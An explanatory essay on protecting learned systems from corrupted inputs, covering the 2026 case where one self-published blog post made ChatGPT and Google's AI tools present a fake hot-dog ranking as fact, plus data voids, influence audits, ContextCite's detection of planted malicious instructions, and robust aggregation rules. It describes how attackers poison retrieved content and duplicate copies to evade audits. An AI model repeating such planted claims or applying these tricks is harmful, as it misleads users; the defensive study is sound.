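# Protecting learned systems from a single corrupted input by weighing several sources of evidence

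## How one bad input can decide the output

A learned system is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. Spam filters, the vision software in driverless cars and chatbots are all learned systems, and all take in outside evidence such as flagged emails, camera images and web pages. Some of that evidence will be wrong, for example because a sensor drifts, a supplier mislabels a batch of training data or somebody publishes a lie. Researchers who work on robustness to corrupted inputs study how much damage such an error can do and how to limit it. The main approach is to combine several pieces of evidence so that no single piece determines the result. Much of the mathematics comes from statistics and from distributed computing, where engineers build reliable systems out of machines that may fail.

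Chatbots that search the web supplied an unusually clear case of failure in February 2026.

### One blog post

Lily Ray, a specialist in search engine optimisation (getting web pages to rank highly), told BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain that people were steering AI answers just by publishing articles on their own websites. Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he tried this himself by posting "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal site, which gets little traffic. He ranked himself first, above some real reporters, who had given permission, and some invented ones. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, he credited himself with 7.5 hot dogs at a 2026 South Dakota contest that does not exist.

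Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI products were presenting the ranking as fact. Google's chatbot, Gemini, and AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above Google's search results, reproduced the text almost word for word. Some answers noted that the claims might be a joke. Germain then added the words "this is not satire" to the post. Landymore reports in *It's Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People* that this seemed to work, even though the only evidence that the page was serious came from the page itself.

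Anthropic's chatbot Claude reportedly did not repeat the claim. Landymore gives Claude credit for that, while Gizmodo leaves open the possibility that Claude was just slower to pick up the page. One test on one question isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later published a rival page ranking herself first, but the answer still named Germain as champion. Germain's best guess is that several pages carried his claim by then, including his own BBC article, which repeated it to explain that it was false. If he is right, her page failed because repetitions of the first lie outweighed it, not because the system had become better at detecting false claims. The answers had changed by the time Gizmodo tried the question. Google's overview stated that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT produced a hypothetical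 podium of famous tech reporters, and traced the story to a single misleading or humorous source only after more prompting.

Google also updated its documentation on 15 May 2026 to clarify that its spam policies, under which it may rank an offending site lower or remove it from results, apply to generative AI responses in Search (*Latest documentation updates*). PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) notes that this added no new rules and that Google has historically needed years to build reliable detection for a new kind of manipulation. Google says in eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* that it already enforced these rules, which is not very reassuring, since the hot dog page had worked under them. A week after the change, the Arabic technology site البوابة التقنية reported in *تحقيق صادم.. روبوتات الذكاء الاصطناعي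 تقع ضحية التضليل بسهولة* (2026) that the same trick had just made Google's tools name someone the best sandcastle builder in the world. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, cites a Cornell Tech paper on why such a policy is hard to enforce at the source.

Companies also use the method to promote themselves. Gizmodo reports that a cannabis gummy brand got AI answers to describe its products as free from side effects, and that an answer about hair transplant clinics in Turkey came straight from the clinics' press releases. Germain also mentions a study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to "best product" questions cited a blog post where a company had ranked itself first. He doesn't name the study, so the figure is only a rough indication of scale.

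### Data voids

Germain chose a subject that one page could dominate. Gizmodo notes that the Google search trend for hot-dog-eating tech journalists is a flat line. Nobody had been asking about the topic, so nobody else had written an answer.

Google had already described this situation in 2024, after AI Overviews answered the question "How many rocks should I eat?" with a recommendation to eat some. NDTV's *"Data Void", "Information Gap"* reports Google's explanation that practically no one had asked the question before screenshots of the answer went viral, and that there was little serious material on it, so satire filled the gap. Google called this a "data void", which here means a question with few or no reliable sources, so that one page can supply the whole answer. According to Search Engine Land, Google also said that it doesn't fix queries one by one but works on updates that improve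 broad sets of queries, including new ones. By that standard, the corrected hot dog answer is weak evidence, because the topic was famous by then, and the sandcastle question, which Google's tools failed, is a better test.

Serious questions can fall into a data void too. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (2026), investigative reporter Justin Elliott describes how a real company's fictional website and unreliable search answers convinced him for a while that he had missed something major in his reporting. The phone numbers listed online for a multinational oil storage company matched those of a Houston baklava caterer, a Dallas-area taxi service and an OB-GYN office.

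### The terms of the problem

A *source* is anything that supplies evidence to the system, such as a sensor, a data supplier, a training example, a document or another model. A *corrupted input* is an input whose content is wrong because of a fault, an honest error or an attack. The *influence* of an input is how much removing or altering it changes the output. Germain's post had about as much influence as an input can have, since without it no chatbot would have had a reason to name him. An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that combines several pieces of evidence into one result, such as a mean, a median or a vote.

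Corruption can enter a learned system during training or during use. Corruption during training changes the model's parameters, the internal numbers that the system adjusts as it learns, and the damage stays after the bad example has gone. Corruption during use arrives with the question and can go away when the bad page or sensor reading does. Gizmodo attributes the hot dog trick to companies scraping the web for data to feed into their models, which sounds like corruption during training. Landymore, following Germain, attributes it to live web searches for answers that the training data lack. The timing favours Landymore's account, because 24 hours is very little time to retrain and release a large model but plenty for a search engine to index a page.

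The damage also depends on whether the corruption is accidental. If sensors err at random and independently, some read high and others low, and the errors partly cancel. The typical error of an average then shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of sensors, which is why people rightly expect more data to help. An attacker's errors don't cancel, because the attacker can pick the worst possible value, push several inputs in the same direction and study the aggregation rule first.

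### Five thermometers

Suppose five thermometers in one room read 20.1, 19.9, 20.0, 20.2 and 19.8 degrees. Their mean is 20.0, and so is their median, the middle value when the readings are sorted. If the fifth thermometer breaks and reads 100, the mean rises by 16.04 degrees, to 36.04. The sorted readings are now 19.9, 20.0, 20.1, 20.2 and 100, so the median rises by only 0.1, to 20.1.

A reading of a million would have pushed the mean above 200,000 and left the median at 20.1. Statisticians express this difference with the *breakdown point*, the smallest fraction of inputs that can push the result arbitrarily far if someone sets them at will. The mean of *n* readings has a breakdown point of 1/*n*, which is one fifth for five readings and approaches zero as *n* grows. The median of five readings has a breakdown point of three fifths, because an attacker must control three readings to move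 the middle value arbitrarily far. For large *n*, the median's breakdown point is close to one half.

The breakdown point is a property of the rule, while the *corruption budget* is the number of sources that the designer assumes may be corrupted at once. A designer who takes the median of five thermometers and budgets for two bad ones is safe from arbitrarily large errors if no more than two go bad. If three do, the assumption is false and the design offers no protection.

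### Why no set of fixed weights helps

Taking a weighted mean, which trusts some thermometers more than others, cannot solve this problem as long as the weights are fixed, as Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) show in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. They study distributed training, in which many machines, called workers, each calculate how the model's parameters should change and a central server combines the proposals, usually by averaging. A worker is "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing, if it may behave in any way at all. The cause can be an ordinary fault, such as a stalled process.

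Write the inputs as $V_1, \ldots, V_n$, where each may be a single number or a long list of numbers, and let the rule be

$$F = \lambda_1 V_1 + \lambda_2 V_2 + \cdots + \lambda_n V_n$$

with fixed non-zero weights $\lambda_i$. Suppose an attacker controls $V_n$ and wants the result to be $U$. The attacker submits

$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\left(U - \lambda_1 V_1 - \cdots - \lambda_{n-1} V_{n-1}\right).$$

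Substituting this into the first formula cancels the honest terms and leaves $F = U$. Since $U$ was arbitrary, anyone who controls one input with a non-zero weight can set the result to any value.

In the thermometer example, the four honest readings add up to 80.2, so an attacker who wants a mean of 25 has to submit 5 × 25 − 80.2 = 44.8. Cutting the suspect's weight from a fifth to a hundredth, and sharing the rest equally among the other four, doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can submit about 515 instead. A weight of zero would stop the attack, but as Blanchard and colleagues remark, the server would first need a way to detect which worker is the bad one.

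To hit $U$ exactly, the attacker must know the weights and all the other inputs, and Blanchard and colleagues assume this full knowledge. An attacker who knows nothing about the other inputs can still ruin the result with a huge value, and so can a broken sensor. The proof depends more heavily on the input being unbounded than on the attacker's knowledge. If the system discards any temperature outside the range from −20 to 50, the highest reading the fifth thermometer can contribute is 50, which brings the mean to 26.04. That error is still bad, but it is bounded. However, a rule that discards some values is no longer a fixed linear combination. Neither is the median, which gives all its weight to one reading and chooses that reading by comparing it with the others. A later section covers rules that limit each source's influence.

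Avoiding fixed weights is not enough by itself. Blanchard and colleagues consider a rule that picks the input with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. It withstands one bad input but not two that are coordinated. Suppose three honest thermometers read 19.9, 20.0 and 20.1, and an attacker sets two others to 340 and 100. The 340 reading raises the mean of all five to exactly 100, and the rule selects the 100 reading because the input nearest the mean always has the smallest total squared distance. Two independent faults would rarely line up this way, so a rule can pass a test with random faults and still fail against an attacker.

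### What more sources can and cannot do

Adding thermometers to a plain average raises the chance that at least one of them will fail. Suppose each thermometer independently has a 1% chance of failing with a wild value, and that one wild value is enough to ruin the mean. The chance of a ruined result is then about 4.9% with five thermometers and about 63% with a hundred.

With the range check in place, adding thermometers reduces the error only if the number of bad ones doesn't grow in proportion. One bad thermometer stuck at 50 moves the mean of a thousand by about 0.03 degrees, compared with 6.04 degrees for a mean of five. But if one in five always reads 50, the mean is 26.04 with either five thermometers or a thousand. Such proportional growth is a realistic assumption for sensors that share a factory defect, or for web pages that cost almost nothing to publish. The number of sources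 is therefore of little use as a measure of safety unless we also know how the system combines them and how many an adversary or a common fault could corrupt.

Even a good rule for combining sources can't help in a data void, where a search may return only one page. The median of the evidence is then that page, and a corruption budget of one covers all the evidence. The system can still fall back on what it learned in training or decline to answer. Google's overview in effect declined once it replied that no such champions were known. A later section covers how to build this behaviour into a question-answering system.

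Blanchard and colleagues' proof also doesn't cover most systems in use. The network in a driverless car, or a language model reading ten web pages, does not combine its inputs with fixed weights chosen by a designer. It may rely on one source for some questions and a different source for others. Nobody can tell from the design which inputs can decide the result, so each input's influence has to be measured.

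## Finding where a single input controls the result

The most direct way to measure an input's influence is to take the input away, run the system again and compare the two outputs. An audit based on this idea has five steps:

1. List every input that can reach the output, including training data, sensors, retrieved pages and the outputs of other models.
2. Trace each input to its origin: the person, company, device or document it first came from.
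3. Remove or replace one input at a time and keep everything else fixed.
4. Record how far the output moves, or whether the answer changes.
5. Rank the inputs by the size of that change.

A safety audit needs to test both removing each input and replacing it. Removing an input shows how much the output depends on its present content, while replacing it shows how much damage it could do after a fault or an attack. With the five healthy thermometers from the previous section, removing any one moves the mean by at most 0.05 degrees, but replacing one reading with 100, as the broken thermometer did, moves the mean by about 16 degrees. An audit that tested only removal would wrongly conclude that no thermometer matters much.

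Replacing a sensor reading takes almost no effort. A later section describes how engineers corrupt one sensor at a time while training a model. Training examples are much harder to audit because the model has already learned from them.

### Training examples

Leave-one-out retraining measures the influence of one training example exactly. An auditor deletes the example, trains the model again from scratch and compares the new model with the original on a test question. Ranking a million examples this way takes a million training runs. Even for a partial check, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) on retraining to validate its results.

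Retraining on identical data can also give a different model, because models usually start from random parameters and see their data in random order. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, note that leave-one-out results are very sensitive to this randomness. It makes sense to first retrain a few times with nothing deleted, to see how much the results vary by chance.

Influence functions estimate the leave-one-out result without retraining. They come from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to machine learning. For a training example $z$ and a test example $z'$, the score is

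$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') = \nabla_\theta L(\theta^*, z')^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(\theta^*, z),$$

where $\theta^*$ stands for the trained parameters and the loss $L$ measures how wrong the model is on an example. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- $\nabla_\theta L(\theta^*, z)$ is the gradient of the loss on the training example. It lists how quickly that loss changes as each parameter changes, and so gives the direction in which $z$ pulls the parameters.
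- $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves around $\theta^*$. Multiplying by its inverse converts the pull into a movement. The same pull moves the parameters a long way where the loss is nearly flat and hardly at all where it curves steeply.
- $\nabla_\theta L(\theta^*, z')$ is the gradient of the loss on the test example, which converts the movement into a change in test loss.

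Dividing the score by the number of training examples estimates how much the test loss would rise if $z$ were removed. A positive score therefore means that $z$ supported the model's answer, and a negative score means that the model would do better without it.

The thermometer readings can serve as a very small training set to test this. The model is a single number $\theta$ that predicts the room's temperature, and the loss is half the squared error. Training on all five readings, including the broken thermometer's 100, sets $\theta$ to their mean, 36.04, and the Hessian is 1. The reading of 100 has a gradient of 36.04 − 100 = −63.96, so removing it should move $\theta$ by a fifth of that, or −12.79. The true movement is −15.99. For a correct test reading of 20, the gradient is 16.04, so the estimated change in test loss is 16.04 × (−12.79), or about −205. The true change is about −129,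 because the loss starts at about 129 and falls almost to zero.

So the approximation picks out the right thermometer (the other four get positive scores) but gets the size of the movement wrong, because it treats the loss of a fifth of the data as a tiny change. With a thousand readings, the estimate would be off by only 0.1%.

Deep networks cause worse problems because the formula assumes that training ended at the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss. As Sindlinger and colleagues explain, a network's loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions, and developers rarely train until the parameters stop moving. The usual fixes make the Hessian invertible but also shift the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect. Koh and Liang already accepted that the theory breaks down for such models, though they found the approximation useful for spotting errors in datasets. The Hessian is also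 hard to store. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it has about 49 billion billion entries, so practical methods use a smaller substitute.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested three of these substitutes. GradSim omits the Hessian and just compares gradients, TrackStar estimates the curvature from the gradients, and K-FAC builds it from smaller matrices for the network's layers. The researchers took a property such as a grammatical construction or a fact, trained one model on all the text and a second on the text without that property, and checked that only the first had learned it. They then tested whether the methods traced the learned behaviour back to the text withheld from the second model. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the property. The models were small GPT-2-type models trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens (word fragments).

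Results on larger models are discouraging for finding a single bad document. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Ruis and colleagues (2025) on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 highest-ranked in only 30–55% of cases. They also cite a finding by Chang and colleagues (2025) that TrackStar did worse than BM25, an ordinary keyword-ranking formula, at retrieving text that states a fact. A document can shape an answer without stating it, so these results don't show that the scores are wrong, but they do mean that a low score isn't enough to rule a document out. It seems safer to treat the top of the ranking as a list of candidates and confirm them by retraining where the budget allows.

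*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever attribution method supports the claim they want to make. An outside reviewer should therefore ask for results from more than one method.

### How few data points can reverse a conclusion

Sometimes the ranking matters less than whether removing a few data points would change a conclusion. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) develops a check for this and applies it to published economics studies. Testing every subset is impractical because there are over a billion ways to remove 4 points from 400, which would take more than 33 years to test at one second each.

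One shortcut gives every data point a weight of 1 and calculates how fast the result changes as each weight falls. It then drops the points whose removal is predicted to move the result most towards the opposite conclusion, and repeats the analysis once without them. If the conclusion flips, this proves that the result is fragile, even if the approximation was rough. If it doesn't, removing some other small set of points might still flip it.

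One of their cases is a randomised trial of 16,561 households in Mexico that estimated how access to microcredit (small loans) affected household business profit.

| Households dropped | Estimated effect | Standard error | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| None | −4.549 | 5.879 | No |
| 1 | 0.398 | 3.194 | No |
| 14 | −10.962 | 5.565 | Yes |
| 15 | 7.030 | 2.549 | Yes |

Removing one household flips the sign, but the original estimate was less than one standard error from zero, so the trial had never shown a loss of profit. That household mostly added noise, since removing it cuts the squared standard error by about 70%. The last two rows are more worrying, because an analyst could report either significant harm or significant benefit by choosing which 14 or 15 households to leave out, less than 0.1% of the sample.

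Results that look solid can also be fragile. Broderick and colleagues found that dropping only 10 of about 22,000 people from a study of Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme, in Oregon made one significant health benefit non-significant, and dropping 73 reversed its sign. In contrast, they had to drop 697 households, or 6.6% of the sample, to reverse the estimated effect of a Mexican cash-transfer programme on poor households in the last period studied.

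These cases differ mainly in the size of the effect compared with the noise in the data. Removing outliers doesn't necessarily help, and neither does collecting more data of the same kind if the fraction that might be bad stays the same. Broderick and colleagues recommend treating fragile results as less likely to hold in a slightly different population, rather than discarding them.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to AI leaderboards in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking users which of two answers they prefer. In a historical dataset of 57,477 votes, dropping two changed the top model from one version of GPT-4 to another. Both votes recorded surprising defeats, against models ranked 43rd and 45th. On MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, changing the top model required dropping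 92 of 3,355 votes. Rankings flip most easily when two scores are close, so the Arena result casts more doubt on the significance of first place than on the reliability of the whole ranking.

### Passages in a prompt

Many language models answer from documents fetched for the question, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Leave-one-out is practical here because the auditor can delete a passage without retraining the model, then calculate how much less probable the original answer becomes. This takes one extra run per passage, so scoring every sentence still takes many runs.

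*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) reduced the number of runs. It deletes random subsets of the text, records the probability of the original answer each time, and fits a linear formula that predicts this probability (on a log-odds scale) from which pieces were present. Each piece's weight in the formula is its influence score. The fit pushes most weights to zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few pieces. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

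ContextCite looks for the text that caused a statement, including text that the model misread, whereas the citations a chatbot prints point to text that supports the statement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it by planting malicious instructions in the context. When the attack succeeded, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

Later results are less favorable. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether deleting a passage can show whether a model took its answer from the passage or already knew it. Leave-one-out had an AUROC between 0.541 and 0.667 on six models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ContextCite scored 0.507 on the one model reported. The paper attributes these scores to the fact that deleting a passage withdraws support from every candidate answer at once, and so doesn't force a choice between them.

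The two findings are compatible. A planted instruction produces an answer that the model would not otherwise give, so deleting it has a large effect. If the model already knew the answer, deleting the passage may change very little. Missing such a passage matters less in an audit of control, because the passage did not decide the result.

Newer methods are mostly designed to use less compute. AttriBoT (2025), for instance, approximates leave-one-out scores efficiently, but these scores still have the main weakness of leave-one-out.

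### Two copies of the same false claim

Suppose a system retrieves five passages to find out when a bridge opened. Passages A and B both give the wrong year, 1931, which B's author copied from A. Passages C, D and E describe the bridge without giving a date. The model learned the correct year, 1913, in training, but it uses a date from the retrieved text whenever there is one.

If the auditor deletes either A or B, the other still supplies 1931. Deleting C, D or E doesn't change the answer either. All five passages therefore get an influence of zero, and the auditor reports that no single input controls the answer, although whoever wrote A controls it completely. The answer returns to 1913 only if the auditor deletes both A and B.

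Random deletion does somewhat better, because it sometimes removes both copies. Suppose each passage is kept with probability one half, and we record only whether the answer is 1931. The answer is always 1931 when A is present, and it is 1931 half the time when A is absent, because B is still there half the time. A linear fit therefore gives A and B a weight of one half each. With $k$ copies, each gets a weight of $(1/2)^{k-1}$, which is a quarter for three copies and a sixteenth for five. An attacker can therefore make each copy harder to detect by publishing more of them, which also makes the false answer harder to remove.

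*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in long documents that repeat a fact, for example in a chart and again in a sentence. Covering one location left 76–94% of the correct answers intact, depending on the model, while covering every marked location left only 20–53% intact. For 41–56% of correct answers, covering one location made the fact look unnecessary even though the answer depended on it. The percentages are rough because the test used only 25 to 32 questions per model, all chosen because a copy was present. ContextCite gave a passage with a copy elsewhere about a third of the usual score, and gave all the copies together about as much as a single passage normally receives, which is close to what the arithmetic predicts.

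If an answer changes only when the last copy of a passage is removed, a leave-one-out audit gives every copy a score of zero, and adding those scores can't reveal their combined effect. The shortcut of Broderick and colleagues also adds individual scores, but it works for averages because each of two bad readings shifts the average on its own. In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, Basu, You and Feizi (2019) developed a correction for removing whole groups of training examples. It improved the estimates for linear models, but someone still has to choose which groups to examine, and fifty passages have more than a million billion possible subsets.

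This is why the audit traces origins before deleting inputs. Inputs that share an origin should be deleted together, with one run for each origin. Yuan and colleagues tried to find copies automatically by asking a model whether each candidate passage established the same fact. Covering the copies that the model detected closed 78% of the gap between covering one location and covering every location, but at page level the model still missed almost half of the copies.

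Sources can also have matching content without sharing an origin. If A and B came from archives that had recorded the date separately, the deletion results would be the same, but the zeros would be good news because neither archive could change the answer alone. A later section covers how to tell copying from independent agreement.

Training data can naturally be grouped by supplier, website or annotator. Grouping also makes exact retraining more realistic. If a million examples come from twenty suppliers, it takes twenty runs, each leaving out one supplier's data, instead of a million runs that each leave out one example. The acceptable change in the result depends on the use and should be set with the final acceptance tests.

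## Choosing a rule that limits each source's pull

An audit shows which inputs can move the result too far. To limit that movement, the designer has to change the rule that combines the inputs. The options are easiest to compare on a short list of numbers, such as the thermometer readings.

### Five rules for single numbers

Most rules for combining numbers give each reading $x_i$ a weight $w_i$ and return the weighted average

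$$\mu = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

If the weights depend on the readings, the proof that fixed weights always fail doesn't apply. Each reading's pull is its weight multiplied by its distance from the result. The upward and downward pulls cancel at the result, so one bad reading can move it arbitrarily far only if that reading's pull can grow without limit.

The mean gives every reading a weight of 1, so the pull grows in step with the distance. The trimmed mean sorts the readings, drops the $m$ lowest and the $m$ highest, and averages the rest:

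$$T = \frac{x_{(m+1)} + \cdots + x_{(n-m)}}{n-2m},$$

where $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$th smallest reading. Dropped readings have a weight of zero. With the broken thermometer, dropping one reading at each end of 19.9, 20.0, 20.1, 20.2 and 100 leaves a mean of 20.1. Designers often set the trimming as a percentage, which can go wrong when there are few sources. Ten percent of five readings is half a reading, which rounds down to none, so a "10% trimmed mean" of these thermometers is just the ordinary mean of 36.04.

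The median minimises the sum of absolute distances $\sum_i |x_i - \mu|$, whereas the mean minimises the sum of squared distances. When the median is written as a weighted mean, a reading at distance $|e|$ from it has weight $1/|e|$, so every reading pulls equally hard, however far away it is.

The Huber estimator, which dates from 1964, treats nearby readings like the mean does and distant ones like the median does. With $e_i = x_i - \mu$, its weights are

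$$w_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |e_i| \le k,\\ k/|e_i| & \text{if } |e_i| > k.\end{cases}$$

The pull grows with distance up to $k$ and then stays at $k$. Redescending estimators go further and let the pull fall back to zero. A common one is Tukey's bisquare, with weights

$$w_i = \begin{cases} \left(1 - (e_i/k)^2\right)^2 & \text{if } |e_i| \le k,\\ 0 & \text{if } |e_i| > k.\end{cases}$$

| Rule | Weight of a very distant reading | Breakdown point, many readings | Efficiency on clean normal data |
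|---|---|---:|---:|
| Mean | Same as any other | Near 0 | 100% |
| Trimmed mean (10% at each end) | 0 | About 10% | About 94% |
| Median | Shrinks as 1/distance | 50% | About 64% |
| Huber, $k = 1.345\sigma$ | Shrinks as 1/distance | 50% | 95% |
| Bisquare, $k = 4.685\sigma$ | 0 | Near 50%, from a good start | 95% |

Efficiency here is the variance of the mean divided by the variance of the rule, when every reading is good and the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The lecture notes *Efficiency of Robust Estimators* give the median's efficiency as $2/\pi$, so a median of 100 good readings is about as precise as a mean of 64. The figure for the trimmed mean comes from the textbook chapter *Robust estimators*, and the settings of $k$ come from *Robust Regression in R* (Fox and Weisberg, 2018).

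The Huber estimator's breakdown point follows from the cap $k$ on each reading's pull. If $b$ of the $n$ readings are bad, they can pull with a total strength of at most $bk$, while the good readings can pull back with up to $(n-b)k$. As long as the bad readings are a minority, the estimate stays within a finite distance of the good ones. This argument holds only if the bad readings cannot inflate $k$, but $k$ is a multiple of $\sigma$, which the designer usually has to estimate from the same possibly corrupted readings.

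The ordinary standard deviation is a poor choice for this. A popular check discards any reading more than three standard deviations from the mean, but *Robust estimators* warns that the check can miss outliers because they inflate both the mean and the standard deviation. The five thermometer readings have a standard deviation of 35.8, so the reading of 100 is only 1.8 standard deviations from the mean and passes. With five readings, none can be more than 1.8 standard deviations from the mean, however extreme it is.

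### One Huber step

A safer estimate of spread is the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median of the readings' distances from their own median. For the readings 20.1, 19.9, 20.0, 20.2 and 100, one step of the Huber estimator goes as follows:

1. Start at the median, 20.1.
2. Calculate the distances from it: 0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 79.9. Their median is 0.1, which is the MAD.
3. Divide the MAD by 0.6745 to get 0.148. As *Robust Geodesic Regression* (2020) explains, half of all normal values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so this division turns the MAD into an estimate of $\sigma$.
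4. Multiply by 1.345 to get $k = 0.199$.
5. Assign the weights. Three readings get a weight of 1, the reading of 19.9 is just outside $k$ and gets 0.997, and the reading of 100 gets 0.199/79.9, or about 0.0025.
6. Take the weighted average, which is 20.10.

The broken thermometer now pulls the estimate upwards with a strength of 0.0025 × 79.9, or about 0.2, and the reading of 19.9 pulls it downwards with the same strength. The two pulls cancel, so further steps would not change the estimate. If the thermometer had read a million, its weight would have been smaller and its pull the same.

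The bisquare has a cut-off of 4.685 × 0.148 = 0.69 and gives the reading of 100 a weight of zero. One step from the median gives 20.06, close to the four working thermometers' average of 20.05. But the result depends much more on the starting point. If the bisquare started at 100 with the same cut-off, it would give all four good readings a weight of zero and stay at 100. Fox and Weisberg describe a standard remedy, the MM-estimator, which starts from a cruder fit with a high breakdown point and then refines it.

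The MAD can also fail. If three of five thermometers round to whole degrees and all read 20, the MAD is zero, and so is $k$. Setting a minimum $\sigma$ based on the sensor's known noise avoids this.

The same weights work when a system fits a line to data, with $e_i$ as the distance between an example and the line. Fox and Weisberg fit the prestige of 45 occupations to their income and education levels. Ordinary least squares, the equivalent of the mean, gives income a coefficient of 0.60, which rises to 0.87 when they remove two occupations, ministers and railroad conductors. The Huber estimator gives 0.70 and the bisquare 0.78, without anyone choosing which occupations to remove. The weights reflect only how poorly these two occupations fit the pattern of the others, and nothing suggests that their data contain errors.

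When fitting a line, estimators of this type can also be vulnerable to training examples with high leverage, meaning unusual input values. One such example can tilt the line towards itself until its distance from the line looks normal.

### What the protection costs

The median's 64% efficiency relative to the mean assumes clean data. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, argues that 5–10% wrong values are normal in real datasets, and cites a spot check of medical data at a clinic that found 8–12% gross errors. These rates are old and may not match a modern data pipeline, but the effect of a given contamination rate on efficiency is the same. If 10% of the readings come from a distribution three times as wide as the rest, the mean's efficiency drops to about 70%, roughly level with the median. A trimmed mean that drops 6% of the readings at each end stays above about 95% efficiency for any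 contamination up to 10%.

A Huber estimator tuned to lose 5% efficiency on clean data gives up little in return for protection against a corrupted source, so it seems a reasonable default for single numbers. The median is simpler to explain and has no settings, which can matter more than precision when someone outside the team has to check the system.

For some problems, none of these rules is right. Hampel gives the example of average income, where a few very large values belong in the average, so a rule that discounts them gives the wrong answer. He also advises setting outliers aside and examining them separately. This is good advice for a learned system too, since a thermometer with a weight of 0.0025 probably needs replacing.

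A high breakdown point also doesn't guarantee a small error. Suppose a tenth of a large set of readings are bad and all lie above the good ones. The median of the whole set is then at the 56th percentile of the good readings, which for normal errors is 0.14 standard deviations too high. If 40% are bad, the error is nearly a full standard deviation. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, show that no rule can avoid this kind of error. An attacker can add bad readings to two slightly different sets of good ones so that the mixtures are identical, and then no calculation can determine which set was real.

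### Votes

When sources such as classifiers output labels instead of numbers, there is no median to take, but the labels can be counted as votes. Each source's influence is then limited to one vote.

Suppose $N_A$ voters choose the winning answer A and $N_B$ choose the runner-up B, with a gap of $G = N_A - N_B$. An attacker who controls one voter does the most damage by switching a vote from A to B. This lowers $N_A$ by one and raises $N_B$ by one, so the gap shrinks by two, and no other change to a single vote shrinks it by more. After $r$ changed votes, the gap is at least $G - 2r$, so A still wins if

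$$2r < G.$$

Every other answer started at least as far behind A as B did, so the condition covers those answers too. This is a certificate, a proof that the output cannot change within a corruption budget of $r$. If ten voters split 7, 2 and 1, the gap is 5 and the certificate covers two corrupted voters, who could at worst narrow the vote to 5 to 4. Three corrupted voters could make B win 5 to 4.

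The count depends on what the attacker can do. Adding a vote for B or deleting one for A shrinks the gap by only one, so an attacker who can add voters but not alter existing ones would have to add five voters to force a tie. A corrupted source that feeds three voters can shrink the gap by six. If the voters have unequal weights, the designer has to assume that the heaviest $r$ are corrupted, and A is safe if the gap exceeds twice their total weight.

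This kind of certificate guarantees that an answer is stable, but the answer may still be false. If ten voters all copy the same false page, the vote gap is as large as possible even though their answer is wrong. A later section applies the certificate to models trained on separate data.

### Lists of a million numbers

In distributed training, each machine sends a vector, a list with one number for every parameter of the model. The simplest extension of the median to vectors is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of the machines' first numbers, then of their second numbers, and so on.

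Its weakness is that the error grows with the number of coordinates. If each of $d$ coordinates is off by $c$, the whole vector is off by $c\sqrt{d}$, by Pythagoras' theorem. With a tenth of the vectors corrupted, $c$ can be 0.14 standard deviations, as above, so the total error is 1.4 standard deviations for 100 coordinates and 140 for a million. With a million coordinates, a typical honest vector is also about 1,000 standard deviations from the true centre, but averaging many honest vectors reduces that noise without removing the error from corruption.

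The geometric median treats each vector as a whole and is the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to all the vectors. *The Geometric Median and Applications to Robust Mean Estimation* (2023) describes Weiszfeld's algorithm as the best-known way to find it. The algorithm repeatedly takes a weighted average, weighting each vector by one over its distance from the current estimate. As with the ordinary median, every vector pulls equally hard, and a corrupted minority cannot move the result arbitrarily far.

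Even so, its error can grow with $\sqrt{d}$, as *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) states. The cause is geometric. If each coordinate has noise $\sigma$, the honest vectors lie about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from the centre in nearly perpendicular directions. When the estimate moves a distance $\delta$ off centre, most of each honest vector's pull points sideways, and only a fraction of about $\delta/(\sigma\sqrt{d})$ points back. Corrupted vectors placed far out in a single direction all pull at full strength. If they make up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the total, the pulls balance at

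$$\delta \approx \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,\sigma\sqrt{d}.$$

For a tenth corrupted, this is about $0.11\,\sigma\sqrt{d}$, not much better than the coordinate-wise median.

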